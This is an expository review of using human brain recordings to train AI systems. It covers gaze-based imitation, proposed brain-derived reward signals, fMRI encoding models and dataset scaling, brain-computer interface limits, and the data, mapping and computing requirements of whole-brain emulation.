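The Atari-HEAD dataset pairs people's actions in Atari games with recordings of where they were looking. Researchers have used such data to train a network to predict where a person would look in each frame, then given the predicted gaze map to the imitating agent along with the image. This generally improves the agent's play, and the trained system doesn't need an eye tracker. Gaze data shows where people looked, but not what they concluded or what they noticed from the corner of the eye.

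Gaze would be a useful baseline for brain data. In the Brain2Model driving experiment, the volunteers' headsets recorded their eye movements along with the EEG. Training a scene model on gaze from the same drives would show whether the EEG added anything beyond what a small eye-tracking camera could have recorded.

### Two proposals for large models

In January 2026, Donoso proposed using brain signals in two stages of training large general-purpose models. Reinforcement learning from human brain would use these signals to extend the current practice of rewarding a model according to people's ratings, which Donoso argues capture only part of how people value things. Chain of thought from human brain would use brain activity to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. Donoso thinks this reasoning suffers because models lack anything like the control that the prefrontal cortex exerts in people.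 Neither method has been tested yet.

For the reward method, researchers would presumably need brain recordings from many people as they judge a model's answers, along with ordinary ratings of the same answers to show what the recordings add. A decoder that is right 75% of the time about which of two answers a person prefers provides about 0.19 bits of information per judgement. A reliable click on the preferred answer provides one bit, as much as about five decoded judgements. The method would therefore make sense only if the brain data contained something that a click leaves out, such as how strongly a person feels or an unease they can't explain.

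The reasoning method looks harder. It would need recordings of people solving problems, aligned in time with the steps of their reasoning. Many of those steps are unspoken, so nobody can label them directly, and fMRI is too slow to separate them. Developers can already improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers, which requires no record of how a person would reach them.

### Super Mario in the scanner

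Researchers can also work in reverse, training agents without brain data and then checking how well the agents' internal activity predicts a human player's brain activity. In 2026, a team did this with five people who had each played *Super Mario Bros.* in an fMRI scanner for about 15 hours. They trained small networks of the same design on images from the game, but with different goals. One learned to play by reinforcement learning, others learned to imitate a particular player's button presses, and another learned to reproduce the features that a large image-recognition network finds in each frame. The team also included an untrained network.

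The network trained by reinforcement learning predicted the players' brain activity best, followed by the imitators, the vision network and the untrained one. The order was consistent, but the differences amounted to less than 1 per cent of the variation in the fMRI signal. All the networks predicted activity well in the same brain regions, mainly those involved in vision and attention. The networks that had learned to act had no advantage in the regions that plan and control movement, which suggests that learning to act had not made them resemble those regions.

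The untrained network probably did so well because the game keeps showing the same few images. Even random filters preserve enough of the picture to reveal when Mario jumps, and a regression can link that to the player's brain activity. Predictions were much worse for every network on two levels that the team had held back.

This kind of test can show whether one training goal produces features more closely related to brain activity than another's. Here, the networks predicted brain activity better as they improved at playing or imitating. But the test can't show that the players learned by the same method as the best network, especially when its margin over an untrained network is so small.

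The study also doesn't show whether brain data would improve an agent, because the fMRI recordings never influenced the networks. Researchers would have to train a player on the recordings and see whether it plays better. The two unfamiliar levels would be the best test, because the reinforcement-learning player did not improve on them however long it trained on the others.

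## How much human brain data is there, and is it enough?

The brain-training experiments described so far used small amounts of data, such as 6.4 hours of recordings from each listener in the first speech study. Larger collections now exist, and a much larger one is planned. The existing data are enough to predict roughly how an average person's brain will respond to a film, but not nearly enough to train a large model from scratch. Nobody knows how much they would improve a model already trained on text and images.

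### The largest datasets

Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts the fMRI response that a film, sound recording or text would produce. It makes a prediction every second for about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Three existing networks turn video, sound and text into features, and TRIBE v2 learns to translate these features into brain activity (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*).

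The paper reports more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but the main training run used only 451.6 hours from 25 people. Four of them supplied 268.7 of those hours. Recordings from the other 695 people were used to test the model on people it had not been trained on. These recordings are also quite repetitive. In the Human Connectome Project, for example, 176 people watched the same hour of film, which produced 178.7 hours of scans.

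On those 176 people, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the median viewer's correlation with it. The model can match the average better than most viewers do because each viewer's scan contains noise, which averaging removes. But a correlation of 0.4 means that the model explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in the average. If every part of the brain responded equally to films, the median viewer's correlation of about 0.2 would imply that a perfect model could reach a correlation above 0.9. The real ceiling is presumably lower, since some regions hardly respond to films.

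In June 2026 Meta presented Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs text from MEG recorded while people type. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports that nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the scanner and together typed 22,000 sentences. The system got 39 per cent of words wrong on average, and 22 per cent for the best volunteer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Earlier systems that worked without surgery had mostly reached single-digit word accuracy, according to The Next Web (2026), although the first Brain2Qwerty reached about 48 per cent.

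Some of that accuracy comes from a language model rather than from the brain recordings. *Text Without Typing* describes how the system decodes characters, combines them into words, and then corrects the words with a language model of about 4 billion parameters. The language model was trained to predict which words are likely to follow one another, so 61 per cent of words correct doesn't mean that the MEG contained 61 per cent of the text.

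In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project that aims to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford wouldn't disclose how much. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments, each on a new area of mental life. Volunteers will do the first tasks twice, once in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and once wearing MEG sensors that allow some movement. The 7-tesla scanner's stronger magnet picks up finer detail than the 3-tesla scanners behind TRIBE v2's training data. The institute promises to make the data and models freely available to researchers.

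Researchers can also pool published datasets. Hugging Face user cbarbano's *Open-fMIND* combines 322 public fMRI datasets from 11,379 people, but with only about half an hour of data per person.

| Data | People | Total hours | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2, main training (fMRI) | 25 | 452 | 18 hours |
| TRIBE v2, new people (fMRI) | 695 | 666 | 57 minutes |
| Open-fMIND (fMRI) | 11,379 | 6,044 | 32 minutes |
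| Brain2Qwerty v2 (MEG) | 9 | 90 | 10 hours |
| Stanford, planned (fMRI and MEG) | About 100 | About 14,000 | 140 hours |

None of these recordings can distinguish one neuron from another. The best comparison at that resolution is a model of mouse visual cortex that Wang, Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that they trained the model on activity recorded while mice watched action films, and that it could then predict how neurons would respond to new visual inputs. But the model covers only vision, and the mice presumably didn't understand the films' plots. The most detailed recordings come from animals that don't have language, so a network can't learn language from them.

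The Stanford team hopes to get round this with what it calls super-resolution. It proposes that a model trained to match fine-grained fMRI, fast MEG and behaviour together will reveal brain activity in more detail than any of them alone, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This could work to some extent, because each imaging method rules out some patterns of activity that the other allows. However, many patterns across tens of thousands of neurons would produce the same fMRI and MEG signals, so the model's choice between them would be a guess. The obvious test would be to compare its output with recordings from people who have implanted electrodes.

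### How accuracy grows with more data

When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on increasing amounts of data from the four heavily scanned people, its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of hours:

$r \approx a + b\log_2 h$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and real activity, $h$ is the hours per person, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Every doubling of $h$ adds $b$ to $r$, so going from 40 to 80 hours raises $r$ as much as going from 10 to 20. They saw no plateau, and they cite several earlier neuroscience papers with similar results. GMagazine also lists Brain2Qwerty v2's accuracy as log-linear in the amount of data.

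The absence of a plateau is encouraging, but each doubling takes twice as many hours as the last. The four people averaged 67 hours each. Stanford's 140 hours would be about one more doubling, but if the team divides the time equally between fMRI and MEG, each person will spend only about 70 hours in the fMRI scanner. Any large improvement in predicting fMRI would then have to come from more people, a better scanner or more varied tasks. Even a volunteer who spent 16 hours a day in the scanner for a year would provide only six and a half doublings over 67 hours. The line must also flatten eventually, because no correlation can exceed the noise ceiling.

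The effect of adding people is less clear, because the TRIBE v2 curve varies only the hours per person. There is indirect evidence that one person's data can partly replace another's. D'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the trained model to a new person with at most an hour of that person's scans, and it was two to four times as accurate as a simple linear model trained on those scans alone. Moussa and Toneva's speech model, which needed only a fifth as much data from a new listener, supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows whether data from a hundred people would be much better than data from 25.

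Better instruments help, though it is hard to say by how much. TRIBE v2 did best on the Human Connectome Project, the only one of its datasets from a 7-tesla scanner, but that dataset also had the most repetitions of each film. The difference is starker in the first Brain2Qwerty, which got 32 per cent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG.

A model built for a narrower job can also beat one trained on more varied data. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a model that predicts brain responses to speech alone. In its developers' tests on people listening to stories, it outperformed TRIBE v2, even in visual regions of the brain. TRIBE v2 received no video in these tests, which put it at some disadvantage, although it had been trained partly with missing inputs.

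All these results measure how well a model predicts or decodes brain activity. Brain imitation learning also requires that brain data improve another network's performance on its tasks, and there is much less evidence on how that improvement scales with the amount of data. The best evidence is still Moussa and Toneva's finding that performance on two speech tasks kept improving up to about 48 hours of recordings.

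Engineers could try to make up for the shortage with synthetic data. TRIBE v2 can predict a brain response to any film, so an engineer could train a network on a million hours of predicted brain activity without scanning anyone. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they replaced their mouse recordings with an encoding model's predictions. But TRIBE v2 bases its predictions on features that three artificial networks extract from each film, so a network trained on its output would largely be distilling those three networks. Everything it learned about brains would have to come from the 452 hours of real scans, or a little more if the engineer had adapted TRIBE v2 to new people.

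### Counting words and counting bits

Compared with text, 14,000 hours is tiny. If volunteers heard speech at 150 words a minute the whole time, they would hear

$14{,}000 \times 60 \times 150 = 126{,}000{,}000$

words. At about four tokens for every three words, that makes 168 million tokens, while developers train language models on trillions. Even a single trillion would be about 6,000 times as much. And the 126 million would include repetition. If all 100 people heard the same 140 hours of material, there would be only 1.26 million different words of running text, perhaps a dozen novels.

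Word counts undervalue brain data, however. For each word in a transcript, a recording has a pattern of activity across the whole brain, which may reflect what the listener pictured, felt or expected to come next. A recording of somebody silently watching the sea contains no words but may still be useful. Donoso makes this point by distinguishing brain activity from observable actions. The speech experiments give it some support, since a few hours of fMRI helped one model when a few more hours of audio alone did not.

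The opposite mistake is to count every number that comes out of the scanner. With 20,000 points measured once a second, 14,000 hours of fMRI would produce about a trillion numbers. At 16 bits each, they would fill two terabytes. But most of this is noise. If a measurement has a reliability of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a voxel, and both signal and noise follow a bell curve, the information it carries about the stimulus is

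$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-0.2} \approx 0.16$ bits,

or a hundredth of the space it takes up.

Much of the data is also redundant. Signals from neighbouring points on the cortex tend to rise and fall together, and blood oxygen changes so slowly that one second's image is much like the next. If the 20,000 points behaved like 200 independent signals that each changed every ten seconds, the whole project would yield about 160 million bits about what people saw and heard. At one bit per character, the 126 million words would contain around 630 million bits. I would not put much weight on either estimate, but the two-terabyte figure is clearly misleading. Open-fMIND is even larger, at 4.35 terabytes, partly because it includes every scan divided up according to 52 different maps of the brain.

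Treating everything unrelated to the stimulus as noise risks discarding the volunteer's own thoughts, which are what Donoso hopes to capture. Some of this signal comes from the scanner or the volunteer's breathing, but some may be thought. If somebody watches a film once and starts worrying about work halfway through, the recording contains the worry but has no label for it. Averaging over repeated viewings would remove the worry along with the scanner noise. Asking volunteers to report what they were thinking would help, but only with thoughts they could put into words, which a text model could learn about more cheaply.

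### Do the hands already carry the useful signal?

Strasser (2026), in *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, argues that brain recordings would be a poor source of information about what someone wants even if decoding were perfect. A BCI is a brain-computer interface, and "decoder-only" means that it reads from the brain without writing anything back. Strasser marks the essay as speculative and makes four main points:

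- Muscles come with a natural way to commit to a choice. Thinking about pressing a key does nothing until the finger moves, whereas a decoder could mistake an idle thought for a command.
- Thoughts are bad at pointing. "Move that file" is clear when accompanied by a glance or a mouse click and may not be clear otherwise.
- Neural signals drift from one session to the next, so users have to keep retraining the system.
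- Half an hour of recording yields only 100 to 1,000 useful bits about a person's tastes, far below the 18,000 that behaviour could convey in theory at 10 bits a second.

The last point is the most relevant to training but has the least support. Strasser says the gap exists because most of the signal goes on committing to choices, pointing and correcting errors, but doesn't derive or measure the range. If the range were right, 14,000 hours would provide between 3 million and 28 million bits about people's tastes. That is at most 3.5 megabytes, but it could still be valuable if nobody could get it any other way.

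The other points are easier to test. Brain2Qwerty v2 comes close to a direct comparison of keyboard and brain recordings, because both were made as the volunteers typed. The keyboard recorded what they typed, but the MEG system failed to recover 39 per cent of the words. This result supports Strasser for today's scanners, but is little evidence about a perfect decoder.

Implants do much better. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes a typing implant that reached 22 words a minute. At one bit per character, this is about 1.8 bits a second, or 3,300 in half an hour. That exceeds Strasser's range, though Strasser was counting bits about taste rather than bits of text. The speed was one user's peak, with a language model correcting the output, and it is less than a fifth of a fast typist's, so someone with working hands would be better off with a keyboard.

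Implants also weaken the point about commitment. A decoder can treat an attempted grasp as a mouse click, for example, so idle thoughts need not trigger one. Strasser could fairly reply that such a decoder is just reading the instructions to the hand a little earlier.

The evidence on drift is mixed. Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined 2,319 sessions with 14 people who had implants for up to 7.6 years. On average, 35.6 per cent of electrodes picked up spikes, and this fell by only 7 per cent over the course of the study. The hardware evidently lasts, but an electrode can keep picking up spikes while the neurons near it change. For that reason, the decoder that Rouse and colleagues built for macaques needed retraining every session. Strasser suggests a better test, which is to compare a user's speed on the first and seventh days without recalibration.

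Even if Strasser is right about commands, most of the argument doesn't apply to training data. A volunteer watching a film isn't trying to tell the computer anything, so it doesn't matter whether the recording separates commands from idle thoughts. The researcher also knows what was on the screen, which supplies the missing reference. Strasser accepts that implicit signals such as error responses, arousal and attention can be read continuously, but doubts that they are worth much, and puts 99 per cent of the value in people's conscious choices. Donoso is betting on the opposite. The brain-tuned speech models slightly support Donoso, since their listeners made no choices. But those models improved at understanding speech, and Strasser's claim is about individual taste.

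### Prediction, explanation and the body

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. They debated whether a model that predicts brain activity well also explains how brains work, and whether scientists need to model the body too. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

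Mineault has long argued for learning from brains on a large scale. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposed the human brain as a model for safer AI. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), a review of the past decade of big neuroscience projects, credited advances in AI with giving the field better tools and models for understanding the brain, and warned that people are "very bad at predicting exponential technology". *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, published in The Transmitter, makes the general case for this approach. It calls for bigger models, more computing power and recordings from many species, brain regions and natural settings, on the view that the principles of brain function will emerge from models that capture the brain's full complexity.

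D'Ascoli and colleagues ran classic experiments on the TRIBE v2 model instead of on people, showing it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. The model predicted extra activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each category. It also predicted that sentences would engage the left side of the brain more than lists of unconnected words do. A scientist could use such a model to try out dozens of experiments before paying for a scanner. The results TRIBE v2 predicted were already known, though, and it would be more impressive if it predicted a new one that a later experiment confirmed.

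The main objection is that a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that causal explanation requires researchers to manipulate the parts of a system and see which predictions still hold. Work described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) supports this. Several leading models appeared to predict the activity of monkey neurons equally well. The researchers then used each model to design images meant to make the neurons fire at specific levels, and showed the images to monkeys. The models differed in how well their images controlled the neurons. Prediction scores alone had not shown these differences, but the researchers needed predictive models to find them.

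Another worry is that a model could be accurate without helping people understand the brain. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these networks with Newton's laws, which can be simplified to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A network with millions of parameters may have no such summary.

This part of the dispute matters less for training an agent than for science. An engineer can use a brain signal without understanding it, just as language models learn grammar from writers who couldn't state the rules. The mechanism would matter mainly in unfamiliar situations, as it does with copied behaviour.

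Whether a brain model includes a body matters more. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brunton argues that brains evolved together with bodies and that the ultimate purpose of neural activity is to coordinate the body's movement. A body's springiness and shape do some of the work of controlling movement, so a brain model without a body may attribute to neurons what the limbs do. Movement also determines what an animal senses next. For example, a person who hears a noise turns to look, and the brain then has to process what they see.

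This loop makes behaviour cloning difficult, and the largest human datasets mostly leave it out. d'Ascoli and colleagues say a fundamental limitation of TRIBE v2 is that it treats the brain as a passive observer. Its training data include brain activity recorded while people watched films, but none recorded while their own decisions changed the plot. This gap may hardly matter for a speech model, since people can understand a story while lying still, but it is serious for a robot or a game-playing agent, and more hours of film would not fill it.

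The Stanford project partly fills this gap. In the first round of experiments, volunteers will direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they saw and heard. That adds choices and speech to the recordings, although the scenes apparently won't respond to what the volunteers do.

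## What would whole-brain emulation require?

A whole-brain emulation would remove many of the limits on brain data. To build one, researchers would have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and run a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues organise their 2025 report around these three capabilities. For a human brain, recording is the hardest, because physics seems to rule out recording every neuron at once. The main obstacle to mapping is money. Supercomputers can already run crude models the size of a human brain, but nobody knows the right values for most of the parameters.

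### The minimum standard

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation leaves the level of detail open, so the 2025 report sets a minimum. In the later website version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a minimal brain emulation has to:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of the brain's connections, synapse by synapse
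- distinguish between types of cell
- treat each neuron as at least a point neuron, a simple unit that adds up its inputs and spikes
- run at the timescale of spikes, which is milliseconds

"Nearly all" here means the website's stricter threshold of 95 per cent, not the full-length report's 90 per cent.

The list doesn't mention plasticity, so a model could meet this standard without being able to learn. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a much higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation. Its connections must grow and disappear as real ones do, and each neuron must have several parts that behave differently. It also needs non-neuronal cells, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. No existing model comes close to meeting this standard, and the cost of an emulation could differ enormously between the two.

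### Recording activity

Modellers need recordings of neural activity to adjust a model's parameters, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after a spike, until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They then need separate recordings to test the model. Both steps require data from single neurons, so EEG and fMRI are of little use. In animals, the best tool is usually calcium imaging.

| Brain | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Main limits |
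|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 300 | About half | The body bends and twists |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80 per cent | About one image a second, with the head held still |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a million, all in the cortex | About two images a second; light scatters in deeper tissue |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with a single high-density probe | Requires surgery; sessions last 10 to 20 minutes |

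The worm has only 300 neurons, but they are hard to record because its head, a twentieth of a millimetre across, swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, no current algorithm can follow the neurons through all of the worm's contortions. Fruit flies are difficult because air tubes and fat in their heads get in the way of the light used for recording.

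Even in the zebrafish, recording speed is a problem as well as coverage. Calcium imaging of the whole brain is about 100 times too slow for the fastest neurons, so it blurs many spikes into one gradual change in brightness. Voltage imaging, a newer method, uses proteins sensitive to a neuron's voltage. Researchers have used it to record roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, although they presented data from only one fish. The signal is weak, and the bright light needed to see it damages cells, which usually limits sessions to minutes.

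Schons calculates that sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. At the same rate, a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion. The largest mouse recordings image a million neurons twice a second, which gives 2 million measurements a second, one seven-thousandth of the whole-brain figure for mice. Better microscopes will narrow the gap, but a microscope that scans more neurons has less time for each, so the signal becomes noisier. Schons suggests in the guide that whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be feasible in humans.

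Observing brain activity is also a poor way to find out what causes what. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can test this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, by switching one neuron on and seeing which others react.

A fruit fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. However, its connectome shows that only about 0.01 per cent of these pairs are connected by a synapse. If neurons without a synapse between them have no direct effect on each other, about 2 million pairs remain to be tested.

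Experiments on worms cast some doubt on whether wiring alone is enough to predict how signals spread. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel outside synapses.

### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, researchers kill the animal and preserve its brain with chemicals. They then cut the brain into slices, often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

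The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so each voxel in the images has to be 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 20 nanometres, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. A single error in tracing it can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong neuron.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Twenty of them running day and night would need about four years to photograph a mouse brain. A human brain is more than 2,000 times larger, and photographing one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

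Expansion microscopy may offer a way round this. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. They can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes produce only shades of grey.

Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one 91-beam electron microscope. But they used a standard light microscope, which is much cheaper. Faster light microscopes already exist, but their resolution is not yet fine enough.

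The greatest expense has been proofreading, which means correcting tracing errors by hand. A fruit fly neuron takes about 20 minutes to proofread, but a large neuron from the mouse cortex can take 40 hours. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread the output fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons. The first release of the human sample, which is similar in size, included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

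In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of a complete mouse connectome at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Two developments since then could change this:

- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode. Software can then recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap or a damaged slice.

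Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure looks more realistic, because dividing the 2023 proofreading estimate by 84 still leaves $83 million to $250 million before imaging costs. To reach $100 million, expansion microscopy would have to make imaging much cheaper too.

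The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for small animals such as larval zebrafish. In mice, it is still more than $1,000. To map a whole connectome for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. The human figure is a ten-thousandth of the current cost for small animals, whose neurons are much easier to trace.

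The images also need a great deal of storage. With voxels 10 nanometres across and two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. A human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, or 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. (The website gives half these amounts, which would be correct for one byte per voxel.) By one estimate, the world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. But software can already compress such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing. At that factor, a human brain would fill around 16 to 22 exabytes, which would be expensive but possible to store.

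### What a wiring map leaves out

A complete connectome would show where the synapses are but not everything they do. Synaptic strength may be the easiest missing property to recover. Holler and colleagues compared electrical recordings with electron microscope images in the mouse cortex and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. If that holds throughout the brain, modellers could estimate strengths from the images they already need to map the connectome.

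Receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals at the synapse, are harder to identify because electron microscopes reveal very little about them. Their type affects how strongly and for how long the receiving neuron responds. Expansion microscopy can label around 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue, but so far only in small samples. Electron microscope maps also often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, which are only about two nanometres wide.

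Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across large areas and for seconds to hours. They include dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides. Even the worm, with 300 neurons, has at least 461 known pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor. Researchers have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. However, they have validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators, including neuropeptides. A model without these signals might represent a brain in one state, such as calm wakefulness, but fail to become hungry, frightened or sleepy.

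Since nobody can record all the neurons in a large brain, Zanichelli and colleagues propose working out what each neuron does from its structure. Researchers would first collect complete maps, chemical labels and recordings from small animals, preferably with all three from the same animal. They would then train a model to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, and apply it to larger brains for which only the structure is available.

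This is the most important uncertain step in the plan. The link between synapse size and strength is encouraging, and neurons in different animals share much of their basic machinery. But a rule that works in a fish may fail in a human, and there would be few human recordings to check it against. Schons calls the approach speculative and thinks it has received surprisingly little attention. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a good place to test it, because researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons there before they mapped the wiring.

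Using wiring and activity data from the same individual matters because brains differ. Even among worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can vary from one animal to the next. If a modeller combines one worm's wiring with another's activity, some of the mismatch between the model and the recorded activity will come from differences between the worms rather than flaws in the model.

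### The plasticity gap

A connectome records a brain's connections at one moment, but in a living brain those connections keep changing. Heavy use makes some synapses stronger or weaker for a few seconds, and other changes last for hours or days. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new branches and lose old ones.

Modellers have reasonable equations for the fastest changes. For lasting ones, a common starting point is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A simple version is

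$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in strength, $\Delta t$ is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest possible changes, and $\tau$ sets how close together the spikes must be. If $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces about 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds only 5 per cent.

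Real synapses don't follow this rule exactly. How they change also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether the spikes come in bursts. Finding better rules is hard because researchers need to see the same synapses before and after they change, and the methods that map every synapse work only on dead tissue. Electrical recordings from slices of living brain can follow a few synapses for some hours, but synapses may behave differently in a living animal.

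Many modellers leave out lasting plasticity, so the connections between neurons stay fixed. An emulation like this could still react to what it saw and keep a phone number in mind while some of its neurons kept firing, but it would retain nothing once that activity died away. It couldn't remember the start of a conversation, get used to a constant noise over several minutes, or improve with practice. Small errors would also build up, because the emulation couldn't adjust its synapses as real brains do to keep activity from fading out or running out of control. Its behaviour would probably be plausible for seconds or minutes at best.

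That estimate is a judgement, since nobody has a mammal emulation to test. People with severe amnesia can hold a sensible conversation and forget it soon afterwards, which suggests that losing one kind of memory need not make behaviour incoherent. But their brains still adapt in many other ways, such as by learning new physical skills, which a fully frozen emulation couldn't do.

### Running the model

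The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a type of point neuron. Its voltage $V$ follows

$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$

where $I(t)$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the cell's electrical resistance, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting voltage, and $\tau_m$ determines how quickly it returns to rest. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. A computer needs only about 4 to 40 calculations to simulate a millisecond of this.

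A point neuron has no shape, so it makes no difference where on the cell an input arrives. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can set off a local spike that scattered inputs would not. A multi-compartment model captures this by dividing the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through. A piece with realistic channels needs several hundred to more than a thousand calculations per millisecond. Detailed models have thousands of pieces, although two to five may often be enough. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation requires, and modellers can find out only by building models with and without it.

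Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would require 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total, and about 0.1 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). On the website, they give the same memory estimate but 5 to 10 petaflops, 50 to 100 times as much computing. For a human brain, they estimate 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about 10,000 petaflops.

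At the lower computing estimate, one Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip could do the calculations for a mouse brain, but storing the model would take four to seven chips, because each has 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing a human model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 chips. At the higher computing estimate, the gap between computing and memory requirements is smaller, but the website still lists memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

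Memory has to be fast as well as large. When a neuron spikes, the computer looks up thousands of synapses but does very little arithmetic on each one, so its processors spend much of their time waiting for data. If the receiving neurons are on other chips, the data also has to travel through cables. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. The neurons also had only about 600 synapses each on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number according to Schons.

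Simulating plasticity would require even more memory, because a learning rule needs each synapse's recent history. If synapses were as densely packed throughout the mouse brain as in the mapped cubic millimetre, 1 to 2 terabytes would provide about four to nine bytes per synapse. That is enough to store which neuron the synapse leads to and how strong it is, but leaves little room for its history.

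An emulation also needs a body, real or simulated, to provide sensory input and carry out its movements. It isn't clear how closely the body must match the original. Movement skills depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood and motivation. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant remain recognisably themselves. An emulation that could learn might adjust to an approximate body in the same way, but one that couldn't learn would need a body that fitted from the start.

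### Cost and date estimates

Schons's early 2026 estimates for the first convincing emulations are meant to be optimistic. They are based on technical trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers.

| Brain | Cost | Date | How far off this could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | In three to eight years | No separate range |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
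| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Given those error bars, a human emulation could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive in the 2090s. The mouse and human estimates also assume that emulations of smaller brains succeed first.

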